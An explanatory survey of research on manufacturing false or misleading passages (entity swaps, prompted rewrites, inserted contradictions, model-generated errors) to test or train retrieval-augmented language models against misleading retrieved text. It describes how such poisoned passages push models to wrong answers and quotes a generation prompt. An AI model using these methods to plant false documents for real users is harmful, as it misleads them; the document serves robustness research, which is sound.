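# Generating false and misleading passages to train language models for robustness

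## What is a misleading passage, and why train a model on one?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. This gives the model access to facts that it never learned or that have changed since its training, but it also exposes the model to any errors in the documents. Some researchers therefore train models on many deliberately falsified passages, hoping that the models will become less likely to follow false ones. It is harder to establish whether this training also helps against the errors in real documents.

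### How a retrieval-augmented system answers a question

A RAG system has two main parts. The retriever searches a large collection for text relevant to the question. The reader, a language model, receives the question and the retrieved text and produces the answer. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) described this split in a system called DrQA, which had a "Document Retriever" and a "Document Reader". *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its present name.

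Retrievers usually return passages, which are short blocks of text, instead of whole documents. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) split the December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into about 21 million blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. Lewis and colleagues also used 100-word blocks from a December 2018 copy.

Their retriever turns the question x and each passage z into vectors, q(x) and d(z), and scores the pair by p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z)·q(x)). The k passages with the highest scores go to the reader (k was 5 or 10 in training). In one of their two variants, the probability of an answer y is then

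p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z),

where the sum runs over the k passages. Each passage counts in proportion to its score, and the score expresses how well the passage fits the question. The formula has no term for whether the passage is true, so a false passage on exactly the right subject can get as much weight as a true one. The standard set-up that *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) uses as a baseline is simpler still: the system joins the retrieved documents to the question, without any further control.

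*Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows the question "who was the creator of victoria's secret" with a retrieved Wikipedia passage. According to the passage, "Victoria's Secret was founded by Roy Raymond, and his wife Gaye Raymond", in San Francisco on June 12, 1977. The reference answer is Roy Raymond, so a model that copies his name from the passage answers correctly.

Researchers commonly score such answers by exact match (EM), the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer after simple normalisation, such as ignoring capital letters. The measure is so strict that in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), "the astros" counted as a miss when the reference was "the Houston Astros". Long answers score even worse, as *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows. The chat model Llama 2 7B gave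 the answer the researchers were looking for on 61.5% of single-step questions, but its EM was 0.5%. EM figures are therefore hard to compare between a system that replies with a bare name and one that replies in sentences.

### Conflict, falsehood and misleading text

Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights during training, as opposed to what it reads in its input. A model can sometimes answer a question from this knowledge alone. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer.

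A knowledge conflict arises when a passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Longpre and colleagues used the term in this sense; *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) also covers conflicts between two retrieved passages. In either case, the contradiction alone doesn't show which side is wrong. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model whose outdated stored answer is that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services, while a passage correctly names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024.

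Such cases are common. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) tested three models on five question-answering datasets without showing them the accompanying documents, then compared their answers with those documents. Llama 2 7B's answers conflicted with the documents on 54% of Natural Questions and 82% of NewsQA, which covers news articles. The lowest conflict rate for any model and dataset was 14%. A model that rejected every passage that conflicted with what it had learned in training would lose a lot of correct information.

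A counterfactual passage is one that somebody has altered or written to support an answer known to be wrong. A misleading passage is any passage that pushes a reader towards a wrong answer, whether or not it states a falsehood. In an example from *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a model asked who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature may receive accurate reports about the 2021 prize and name the wrong winner. ChatGPT's accuracy on the paper's English questions fell from 96.3% with no such documents to 76.0% when four fifths of the input consisted of related documents that lacked the answer.

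To test counterfactual documents separately, Chen and colleagues took questions that the model could already answer and edited the answers in the documents by hand. Models from 2023 tended to follow the false document even when warned in their instructions that the documents might contain errors.

### Why researchers manufacture false passages

Liu and Roth cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions return conflicting evidence when put to Google. Someone still has to work out which sources are wrong. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* asked human annotators to choose reasons for their decision from a list and explain it in their own words. For most questions, a collection such as Wikipedia will also hold few passages that are false on the point at issue. The false passages needed for training are therefore scarce in existing text, and those that exist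 aren't labeled as false.

The proportion of misleading information in the real world is also unknown, changes over time and varies with the source, as Hong and colleagues point out. By altering passages themselves, they could set the proportion and measure its effect, which they could not have done with web pages whose error rate was unknown. They replaced the correct answer with another name, date or number in 0%, 15%, 25% or 35% of the retrieved passages and tested a reader called FiD, which encodes each passage separately before it composes an answer. Its exact-match (EM) score on the test questions fell from 63.3 with no altered passages to 47.7, 40.0 and 30.6 as the proportion rose. With 35% of the passages altered, GPT-3.5 scored 24.2, compared with 36.8 when it was given no passages at all.

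An altered passage also needs no separate labeling, because whoever altered it knows which passage changed and what the true answer is. The label shows whether a passage was altered, which is nearly the same as whether it is false. The exceptions are unaltered passages that are out of date and altered ones that happen to remain true.

### One training instance

The table shows the kind of example Hong and colleagues used to train FiD. The question, the target and the altered sentence come from their paper. The two true passages are shortened stand-ins for the many (up to 50) in a real example.

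| Part | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Question | who was the creator of victoria's secret | – |
| Passage 1 | Roy Raymond started Victoria's Secret in San Francisco in 1977, after he had felt embarrassed buying lingerie for his wife. | original |
| Passage 2 | Victoria's Secret sells lingerie, womenswear and beauty products and is the largest American lingerie retailer. | original |
| Passage 3 | In San Francisco, in June 1977, "Victoria's Secret was founded by Patrick Denham, and his wife Gaye Raymond". | altered |
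| Target answer | Roy Raymond | – |

Hong and colleagues added a discriminator to the reader, a small classifier that labels each passage as original or altered. Training minimises the sum of three losses, L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra. The first is low when the reader produces "Roy Raymond". The second is low when the discriminator labels each passage correctly. The third contrasts altered passages with original ones retrieved for the same question, which keeps the discriminator from favouring the label "original" because most passages are original. With 35% of passages altered, the trained system's test EM was 36.4, against 30.6 without the discriminator. With no altered passages, the two scores were nearly equal (63.2 against 63.3).

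### Two uses of the same passage

A model can also be trained on the opposite target answer from the one in that table, as Longpre and colleagues did. They started with a question q, its answer a and a passage c, and replaced a with a different answer a′ both in the passage and as the target, so (q, a, c) became (q, a′, c′). In the running example, the reader would get passage 3 and be trained to answer "Patrick Denham".

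Training on altered passages addresses a fault that Longpre and colleagues found in their readers, which often ignored the passage and repeated an answer memorised in training. To measure this, they took questions that a reader had answered correctly from the original passage and asked them again with the altered one. If p_o is the share of cases in which the reader still gives the original answer and p_s the share in which it gives the substitute, the memorisation ratio is M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s). Adding altered passages equal in number to 25% of the original training set cut this ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions. It also raised EM on unaltered questions from NewsQA, a dataset the reader had not trained on, from 21.4 to 25.8.

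Bi and colleagues had the same aim. They built ConFiQA, a dataset of counterfactual passages, and trained models on pairs of responses in which the preferred response follows the passage and the rejected one states the actual fact. After training, one model, Qwen2-7B, followed the passage on 74.3% of single-step questions, up from 24.0%.

Other researchers want models to resist misleading passages, and they can use the same passages for training. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) used ConFiQA with equal parts correct and incorrect passages, and trained models to resist the incorrect ones. *DisentQA* (2022) used counterfactual passages to train models to give two answers, one from the passage and one from parametric knowledge. The separation was incomplete, because the answer meant to come from parametric knowledge still changed with the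 passage.

More recent work tries to teach both habits at once. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) first ask the model each question without documents. They then build training records, labelled "context usage" if the model's answer is wrong and the passage is right, and "context resistance" if the answer is right and the passage is misleading or irrelevant. They discard questions on which neither source supports the correct answer.

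A report that training on counterfactual passages made a model more "robust" therefore means little unless we know whether the model was trained to trust the passage or resist it. A model trained to trust the passage will name Patrick Denham with more confidence than before. To be robust to false documents, a model must be trained to resist them, and its training data must also include true passages, or it may learn to distrust everything it retrieves.

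### Four parts of realism

How well such training works may depend on how realistic the passages are, meaning how closely they match naturally occurring ones. Realism covers at least four properties, and a passage can have some without the others.

Fluency is whether the text is grammatical and reads smoothly. The sentence about Patrick Denham is fluent, but the passage is weak on internal coherence, which is whether its parts agree with each other. Denham's wife is called Gaye Raymond, and a few lines later "Raymond" goes shopping for lingerie.

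A misleading passage may also differ from real documents in style and format. The original Victoria's Secret passage breaks off mid-sentence, as blocks of a fixed length often do, and the version with the swapped name breaks off at the same point. When Hong and colleagues had a language model rewrite the passage around an invented founder, the result was coherent and gave him a wife with a matching surname. But it ended with a complete sentence about the company today, so it would probably stand out among 21 million Wikipedia blocks cut to a fixed length.

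A misleading passage can also be judged by how closely it resembles errors that really occur. Real documents go out of date, repeat fabrications or confuse people who share a name; Liu and Roth mention a George Washington who played jazz trombone. A generated passage could be fluent, coherent and correctly formatted but still contain a mistake that no writer would make. It is hard to see, for example, how anyone would come to credit Patrick Denham with Victoria's Secret.

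These gaps create the central difficulty of the approach. In the training data, the altered passages are almost always the false ones, so a model can do well by detecting either false claims or altered text. Hong and colleagues warn that implausible swaps may encourage such shortcuts, and their results give some reason to suspect this. Without documents, FiD answered only 14.7% of the test questions correctly. Yet its discriminator, which examines each passage separately, caught 64.8% of the altered passages when a quarter of the passages were altered, and 95.8% of those it flagged had been altered. These results don't prove that it used a shortcut, because spotting a wrong name is easier than recalling the right one. But a model that cannot name a company's founder can still detect an altered passage if the swap leaves a husband and wife with mismatched surnames. That skill doesn't help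 with a carefully written page that names the wrong founder.

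## How does entity substitution make a false passage?

Entity substitution replaces every mention of the correct answer in a passage with another name, date or number. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) surveys how researchers test models on passages that contradict what the models learned in training. Entity substitution was the most popular method, ahead of negating sentences. Many of these researchers use or adapt Longpre and colleagues' framework, which runs automatically and doesn't need a language model to generate text.

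### From a true passage to a false one

The framework starts from existing question-answering data, in which each question q comes with an answer a and a passage c that contains a. It has four steps:

1. Find the questions whose answer is a named entity. The software library spaCy tags the names in a text, and its entity linker finds the matching entry in Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things.
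2. Record the type of the answer, which can be a person, date, number, organisation or location. Discard the question if the answer fits none of the five.
3. Choose a replacement a′ according to a fixed policy.
4. Replace every occurrence of a in the passage with a′. This gives the new passage c′, and a′ becomes the new reference answer.

One question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?", and its passage gives the date the United States declared war on Germany. Because Germany is a location, the program replaces it with another location and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. The new passage reads "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917".

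The program doesn't need to understand the passage. This makes it fast, and the researcher knows exactly which words have changed. But the lack of understanding also causes most of the defects described below.

### Four ways to choose the replacement

Longpre and colleagues wrote four policies for step 3, each for a different test. The table shows what each policy does to a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven, and gives the grades for samples of 80 to 100 passages from Natural Questions.

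| Policy | Source of the replacement | Example | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | another answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | a Wikidata entity of the same type, within a chosen range of popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Type-swap | an answer of a different type from the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not graded |
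| None (original passage) | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

Fluency is the share of passages in which the new answer was a grammatical replacement. Correctness is the share in which graders, given the question and the altered passage, highlighted the substitute as the answer. It doesn't measure whether the passage is true. Longpre and colleagues did the grading themselves, and the samples are too small for a difference such as 84% against 86% to mean much. Popularity substitution may have scored high on fluency because their experiment with it covered only questions about people, and one person's name fits easily in place of another's.

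Corpus substitution, the standard policy, tests whether a reader model follows the passage when the false answer is the kind of answer found in its training data.

Popularity substitution tests whether a substitute's fame affects how often the reader model follows the altered passage. Longpre and colleagues sorted people into five bands by the monthly page views of their Wikipedia articles. When the original answer had appeared in the model's training data, the model followed the passage more often if the substitute was more famous.

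Alias substitution is a control because the passage stays true and either name counts as correct. The reader still gave some other answer in at least 15% of cases, on questions it had answered correctly before the change. Some of the errors that swaps cause must therefore come from the new wording rather than from conflicting facts.

Type-swap substitution replaces the answer with an entity of a different type, deliberately producing nonsense to test common sense. When a name replaced a number or date, the reader model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time, but only for answers it had seen in training. Longpre and colleagues suggest that such models may be partly robust, by accident, to attempts to plant obviously false answers.

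### Scoring the reader

The score for these tests is the memorisation ratio, M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s). Suppose a reader answers 1,000 questions correctly from the original passages. With the altered passages, it repeats the original answer 200 times, gives the substitute 500 times and gives another answer 300 times. Then p_o = 0.2 and p_s = 0.5, so M_R = 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%.

The ratio excludes the 300 other answers, and this can make a reader look better than it is. A reader that gave 10 original answers, 90 substitutes and 900 wrong guesses would have an M_R of only 10%, even though it rarely followed the passage. Other answers were common in the actual tests. Longpre and colleagues also tested a reader that can only copy words from the passage. Its M_R was close to zero, as expected, but at least 15% of its answers were neither the original nor the substitute, and on NewsQA 27% were.

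They then looked through 40 such answers to corpus-substituted passages. In 47.5% of them, the reader had invented something not in the passage. Another 20% were the original answer or the substitute in different words, so they had failed exact match.

Memorisation also grew with model size. For answers that occurred in the training data, M_R rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. But a large model can still favour the passage. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on 400 examples from NQ-Swap, a set of Natural Questions passages with swapped answers. In 88% of cases, the model gave the passage's answer a higher probability than the answer from its own knowledge. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the newer test compares two fixed answers, while the 2021 models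 had to generate their own.

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, object to swapped answers as a test of reading because they think the score mixes a model's ability to understand a text with its reaction to a text that contradicts what it knows. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer and made two versions of each supporting sentence. One changes the answer, so that Mary Wollstonecraft fights for immigrants' rights. The other keeps the answer but replaces the subject with an invented one in both the sentence and the question, as in "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights".

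Every model tested scored close to 100% on the invented subjects. On the changed answers, GPT-3.5 scored below 70% F1 (a measure of word overlap) with both of its prompts, and GPT-4 did so with one of its two. The sentences were equally simple in both versions, so the conflict must have caused most of the failures. Invented subjects are therefore a cleaner test of reading, but they do little to teach a model to resist a false passage, because the model has no stored fact that contradicts the passage.

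### Training on swapped passages

Longpre and colleagues found that a reader memorised less if its training passages always contained the answer. Retrieved passages often don't, and a reader trained on them learns to answer without them. Passages that are sure to contain the answer are expensive to collect, so they tried altered copies instead. They took the Natural Questions training set, with one retrieved passage per question, and added a corpus-substituted copy of every passage that contained the answer, which gave them 25% more training examples.

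The next table gives the results in percent. M_R comes from altered passages and EM from unaltered ones.

| Test questions | M_R | EM | Change in EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 | −6.0 |
| Natural Questions, development, answer also occurs in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 | +1.5 |
| Natural Questions, development, answer does not occur in training | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 | +7.1 |
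| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 | +4.4 |

The paper gives the first change in EM as −5.0, but a drop from 70.9 to 64.9 is 6.0. The drop isn't surprising, because memorised answers are usually right for questions from the training set and the new reader relies less on memory. The gains are larger where memorised answers were of little use.

All the EM figures come from unaltered passages, so they show that the reader made better use of true text, but not that it could reject a false passage. The fall in M_R suggests that the new reader is less likely to reject one, because when it gives one of the two expected answers to an altered passage, it almost always gives the false one. The gain on NewsQA shows improvement on a different kind of text, but doesn't show that the reader can handle a different kind of error.

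Hong and colleagues wanted resistance, so they kept the true answer as the target. They also used corpus substitution, but applied it to each suitable passage with a probability of 30%, 50% or 75%. Only about half of the retrieved passages contained an answer that they could swap, so they report these settings as 15%, 25% and 35% of all passages. At the 35% setting, about three quarters of the passages with a swappable correct answer had lost it, which helps explain why their readers did so badly at that level.

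### What goes wrong in a swapped passage

Hong and colleagues list three weaknesses of the method. The most visible is context mismatch, in which the new name doesn't fit the text around it. They checked passages for 64 sampled questions by hand and found a mismatch in 27.5% of the passages with a swapped name.

In the Victoria's Secret passage, the program searches only for the full name "Roy Raymond", so it doesn't change his surname where it appears alone, or his wife's surname. A passage about the actor Joe Spano has the same fault. The reference answer, his full name Joseph Peter Spano, occurs once. After the swap, the article is still about "Joe Spano", but its first sentence introduces Jaeden Lieberher, born in 1946, and the next sentence uses "Spano" again.

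The program can also replace too much. When the answer to a question about the Buffalo Bills was 1995, it replaced the year everywhere, including in the name of the season, so the passage opens with "The between 1652 and 1674 Buffalo Bills season". Longpre and colleagues show another passage, about the River Jordan, for which the answer was the country Jordan. The substitute was "His Airness", so the river became "The His Airness River".

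Sometimes the replacement is grammatical but contradicts nearby facts. In another of Hong and colleagues' examples, the southernmost point of Canada becomes Mid Glamorgan, which is in Wales, while the passage still places it in Lake Erie and gives the coordinates of the original island. A grader who checks only whether the replacement is grammatical would accept this passage, so the 84% fluency for corpus substitution doesn't measure how many passages are consistent.

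The five types are also broad. "Number" covers any quantity, so the 3.2 million farmers in one of Longpre and colleagues' passages became "1000 sq metres farmers". Longpre and colleagues suggest sorting answers into finer types. Shaier and colleagues don't use types in their own experiments. They hide the answer, have DistilBERT, a small language model trained to fill gaps in text, propose ten words for the gap, and discard any that match the original. Words chosen this way should suit the sentence better, but the rest of the passage still doesn't change.

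Hong and colleagues' second criticism is that substitution produces only one kind of error, in which another entity replaces the true answer. It never produces a passage that denies the true answer, for example, or one that gives a second answer alongside it. A model trained only on substituted passages gets no practice with these other kinds. Shaier and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on one kind of manufactured conflict didn't easily generalise to others.

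Finally, a random substitute can be another name for the same thing. If the program replaces Samuel Clemens with Mark Twain in a sentence about who wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, the sentence is still true, but its label is "altered". A discriminator trained on it learns to reject a correct statement. Hong and colleagues expect this to be rare.

The method also leaves out every question whose answer isn't an entity. In Hong and colleagues' development data, this excluded 3,099 of 8,757 questions (35%) from Natural Questions and 4,542 of 8,837 (51%) from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Substitution can put a wrong person or year into a passage, but not a wrong explanation of why something happened or wrong instructions for doing something.

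### Why researchers still use swaps

Despite these defects, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a training set of 99,094 swapped passages for *Faithfulness-QA*. They argue that a model's answer shows whether it is following the passage only if the passage contradicts what the model knows. They say no large training set of such contradictions existed for retrieval-augmented models. Like Longpre and colleagues, they want models to trust the passage, so the target answer is the substitute.

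Their program collects 76,953 names, dates and numbers of eight types from Wikipedia text and draws substitutes from this list. A substitute must be 0.3 to 3 times as long as the original and must not already occur in the passage. The whole process took about five and a half hours on one computer without a graphics processor.

Of the 174,640 original questions, 43.3% were dropped. For almost two thirds of these, the program couldn't match the answer to a named entity, often because the answer was a descriptive phrase, a common noun, or a yes or no.

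Ju and colleagues report that all 200 passages in a random sample passed their quality checks. These mechanical checks confirm only that the new name is present, the old one is gone, the text has changed and its length is reasonable. They can't detect a leftover pronoun or an absurd claim. In one of the paper's examples, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the passage later mentions the Amritsar White Sox. Another example, printed as an altered passage, still names the Maldives, the answer that the program was supposed to remove. This may be a misprint, but the check couldn't have caught it, because the example comes from TriviaQA and all 200 sampled passages came from the other source, SQuAD.

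Ju and colleagues haven't yet trained a model on the data, so nobody knows how much these faults matter. An AI agent did the research and drafted the paper, and people supervised and corrected its work.

Low cost is no longer a strong reason to prefer swaps. For *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025), GPT-4o wrote false answers with supporting passages, and a fresh session of the same model checked them. This produced 29,000 usable examples for $77.83, or about 0.3 cents each. Swaps still have the advantage that the true and false passages are the same except for the answer, so any difference in a model's response must come from that change.

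Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *COFFEQA*, use this property to train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher model from very few examples. A pair of nearly identical passages with different answers shows the student exactly where the teacher's answer changes. They keep the five entity types of 2021 but use GPT-4o-mini to choose a substitute of the same type, replace the answer and correct any references that depend on it, leaving everything else unchanged.

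The teacher then tests each new passage. Kehelella and Dutta compute

CFD = CLR / (AA + δ).

AA is the word overlap between the teacher's answer and the intended substitute. CLR is the teacher's loss on the substitute when it sees the passage, divided by its loss when it sees only the question. The small constant δ prevents division by zero. A low CFD means that the teacher gives the intended answer because of the passage. Only passages with a CFD below a threshold go into training.

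With T5 models and between 16 and 256 training examples, the student's average F1 on unaltered questions rose from 66.4 to 69.3 when altered copies made up half of the examples. On test passages with random swaps in the style of Longpre and colleagues, it rose from 66.7 to 69.6. These gains might have been smaller in a comparison with a student trained on ordinary questions. The student without altered copies trained only on the questions about which the teacher was least certain, and Kehelella and Dutta found that such questions make poor training examples.

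Other recent work also uses a language model for part of the process. In *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling how models use context, a language model proposes the substitute, which must fit the passage and differ in meaning from the true answer. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) describes a training method that makes the swap before any passage exists. It starts with a fact in the form of a triple (a subject, a relation and an object) and replaces the object with a similar real entity. GPT-4o then writes a question and a passage to match the false fact. Because this method doesn't edit an existing passage, the new one can't contain leftovers like Gaye Raymond's surname.

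## How does a language model write a misleading passage?

Name swaps leave behind surnames, pronouns and facts that belong to the old answer, but a language model can correct these as it writes. Researchers use language models to write misleading passages in two main ways. In prompted rewriting, they give the model a true passage and tell it to rewrite the passage to support a different answer. In from-scratch generation, they give the model a wrong answer, or only a question, and have it write a new passage.

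### Rewriting a true passage

Hong and colleagues used prompted rewriting to build MacNoise, a set of false passages meant to avoid the faults of name swaps. They tell the model that it is "a novel writing AI" whose job is to make up a story. They then give it a question, a passage and the correct answer, and ask for a version of the passage with a different answer. The new version has to follow three rules:

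1. The passage must still answer the question, and nothing named in the question may change.
2. The length must stay close to that of the original.
3. The original answer must not appear. If the model can't remove it, the text must deny it or stop supporting it.

The first rule keeps the passage on topic. Without it, the model could satisfy the third rule by writing about a different company. The second rule is there because GPT models tend to write too much, but it only partly worked. The rewritten passages had an average length of 123, compared with 106 for passages with swapped names.

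The prompt also suggests three ways to make the change. The model can rewrite the passage so that it no longer supports the answer, replace the entity, or negate the sentence that contains the answer. The last instruction is to use "a completely different style" from the original. This is strange for a dataset meant to be realistic, because the change in style may make the false passages stand out from the true ones around them.

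The prompt doesn't specify the wrong answer, so the model invents one. This doesn't matter when training a reader to resist false passages, because the target is the true answer. Training a reader to follow the passage would require first extracting the invented answer from the text. The model also rewrites each passage separately, so two false passages about Victoria's Secret may name different founders, whereas on the web people often copy the same mistake from one page to another.

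Hong and colleagues sorted 146 rewritten passages by the kind of edit GPT-4 had made:

| Edit | Share | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local revision | 45.2% | the answer and some details around it | Roy Raymond becomes John Thompson, and his wife becomes Gaye Thompson |
| Entity replacement with matching context | 24.0% | the answer, which now fits its surroundings | Middle Island in Lake Erie becomes South Point Island |
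| Global revision | 21.9% | most of the passage | an account of the Buffalo Bills' 1995 season becomes one of their 2020 season |
| Additional context | 8.9% | the answer, with new sentences to support it | Joe Spano becomes Michael Thomas Grant, who is also a singer |

The sample is small, and 8.9% is only 13 passages. The counts come from passages written by GPT-4, which Hong and colleagues used for testing. The cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the training passages and may have made a different mix of edits.

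The rewritten Victoria's Secret passage is an example of a local revision. GPT-4 changed the founder's name, his wife's surname and the later mentions of "Raymond", so "John" feels embarrassed in the department store and "the Thompsons" open a shop. It kept the city, the year and the phrase about ugly nylon nightgowns, so the details around the false name are mostly true. It also added a motive, the need for a more welcoming store, and the passage grew from about 100 words to about 140.

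In the Joe Spano passage, GPT-4 also changed the article's title to the new name. It kept Spano's date of birth and his role in *Hill Street Blues* for the invented actor, and added appearances in *The Good Wife* and *Blue Bloods*.

One of Hong and colleagues' criticisms of name swaps was that they produce only one kind of error. Rewriting helps less with this than one would expect from the prompt. The surrounding text is more varied and more consistent, but in local revision, entity replacement and additional context, which together make up 78% of the sample, GPT-4 still replaces the true answer with a wrong name or date.

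The Buffalo Bills passage has a different problem because the events it describes really happened. The question is when the team last won its division, and the reference answer is 1995. GPT-4 wrote that the Bills won it in 2020 with a 13–3 record, beat Indianapolis and Baltimore in the playoffs, and lost to Kansas City. The reference answer was out of date, and the supposedly false passage partly corrects it, although the Bills have won the division again since 2020. A reader that answered "2020" would be marked wrong despite being closer to the truth than the reference answer.

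The passage contains one clear falsehood. GPT-4 copied the claim that the Bills had made the playoffs "for the seventh time in eight seasons", which was true in 1995 but not in 2020. It also left the title as "1995 Buffalo Bills season". Hong and colleagues found no mismatched context in the passages they checked by hand, but this example shows that a language model, too, can leave in details from the original that no longer fit.

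### Adding a contradiction

A model can also leave the true statement in place and add a false one beside it. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, split this into three steps, each with its own prompt:

1. Choose a sentence from the document, either the most important or the least important one.
2. Write a sentence that contradicts it.
3. Write a paragraph of a chosen length around the new sentence, and add it to the documents.

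The paragraph can go into the same document, which then contradicts itself, or elsewhere in the list of retrieved documents, so that two documents contradict each other. In the second case, the researcher can place the two documents close together or far apart. The length and importance settings control how easy the contradiction is to spot.

Gokul and colleagues used Claude 3 Sonnet and documents from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, to build 1,867 cases that test whether a model notices a contradiction. Of these, 700 contain no contradiction. The same procedure could supply training data, because the researcher knows which sentence is the original. To train a question-answering model, though, the contradicted sentence would have to contain the answer to the question, because a contradiction about a company's product range won't affect a question about its founder.

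When a model expands a false sentence into a paragraph, it can also contradict that sentence. In one example, the original document describes Apple Remote Desktop as a Macintosh application produced by Apple. The added document denies this, but its next sentence calls the program "a software application developed by Apple Inc." The generating model seems to have reverted to what it had learned in training about a familiar product.

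Gokul and colleagues also tried a harder pattern, in which a third document makes it impossible for the first two to both be true. In one example, one document describes a family that always holidays in the tropics in winter, and another describes the same family skiing every winter. The two conflict once a third document limits the family to one holiday a year. Human annotators found a conflict in only 17 of 40 three-document cases. Gokul and colleagues attribute this to the subtlety of the contradictions, but some of the cases may not contain one. In another of their examples, the first two documents are identical, so no third document could make them conflict.

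### How many passages to falsify

The researcher must also decide how many of the retrieved passages to falsify for each question. Hong and colleagues falsify each suitable passage independently with a fixed probability. If three passages contain the answer and the probability is 75%, all three lose the answer in 42% (0.75³) of cases, and the reader can then answer correctly only from parametric knowledge. Training on many such cases may teach the reader to guess.

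Kim (2025), in *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, falsifies at most one passage per question. If N of the retrieved passages contain the answer, each has a 1/(N+1) chance of being falsified, and there is the same chance that none is. When N is 3, each of these four outcomes has a 25% chance. Kim applies the rule only if at least two of the five retrieved passages contain the answer, so at least one true passage always remains.

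Kim uses a gap-filling model (here RoBERTa-large) rather than a prompt to replace the answer, as in Shaier and colleagues' experiments, and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. But the rule for choosing passages would work just as well with prompted rewriting.

Kim trains a compressor, a model that summarises the retrieved passages before the reader sees them. GPT-3.5-turbo writes the target summary from only the passages that still contain the correct answer. The compressor has to produce the same summary from all five passages, so it must learn to leave out the false one.

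Training on altered passages had a small effect. When Kim paired one true passage with one false one, it raised the reader's exact match from 47.7 to 49.1 on Natural Questions, and from 53.8 to 54.0 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata. The same gap-filling method produced the false passages for both training and testing.

### Choosing the wrong answer first

Writing a misleading passage from scratch usually starts with choosing a wrong answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generate passages that contradict the answers a particular model gives from memory. They first ask that model the question without any documents and have it explain its answer. They replace an entity answer with another entity of the same type and reverse a yes-or-no answer. ChatGPT then makes up evidence for the new answer.

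ChatGPT writes its passages without editing an original, so they contain no leftover text and read smoothly. Their errors can still be absurd. One passage states that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and supports this with the French government's official website, a royal palace and a range of museums. The false answer only has to match the type of the correct one, so a city can be replaced by another that nobody would confuse with it. ChatGPT then had to invent the other details to fit.

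The passages also contradict the model's answer, which isn't always correct. On PopQA, ChatGPT answered 44.6% of the questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly, and responded to the rest with some form of "I don't know". In one example, it named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*. The passage written to contradict this answer correctly credits Otto Preminger.

Xie and colleagues kept both kinds of case because they were studying how models respond to any conflict. Anyone using their method to train resistance would have to remove the second kind, or the model would learn to keep its own wrong answers. They would also have to repeat the first step for every model they train, because models differ in what they have learned.

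A more capable generator may not be worth the money. Xie and colleagues used ChatGPT because, in a pilot test with 1,000 examples, models accepted its passages as readily as those written by GPT-4.

### Collecting a model's own mistakes

A researcher can also wait for the model to make a mistake instead of choosing a wrong answer for it. In *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023) show Google's PaLM 2-L five worked examples and a new question from TriviaQA, then ask it to write a document that answers the question and state the answer. They don't ask for anything false. They repeat this 24 times per question, with some randomness in word choice, and get about three different answers on average.

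PaLM 2-L then filters its own output, discarding answers that are correct but worded differently from the reference answer and answers that their documents don't support. Each remaining document supports a wrong answer because the model made a mistake. This left 19,327 examples, about a quarter as many as in the original TriviaQA training data. With 24 attempts per question, the model made nearly 100 attempts for each example kept.

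These mistakes can be more believable than random substitutions. One question lists seven novels, including *Lace* and *Tiger Eyes*, and asks who wrote them. The answer is Shirley Conran, but PaLM 2-L wrote a short biography of Judy Blume and credited her with all seven. Köksal and colleagues point out that Blume also wrote a book called *Tiger Eyes*, which probably caused the confusion. A person could easily make the same mistake, but picking a name at random from a list would be unlikely to produce it.

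Most of the examples are plain errors, such as a wrong date, but some are not false, because the question has an answer that changes over time or has more than one correct answer. For a question about a country bordering Algeria and Libya, the generated document names Niger, which is correct, although Tunisia is too.

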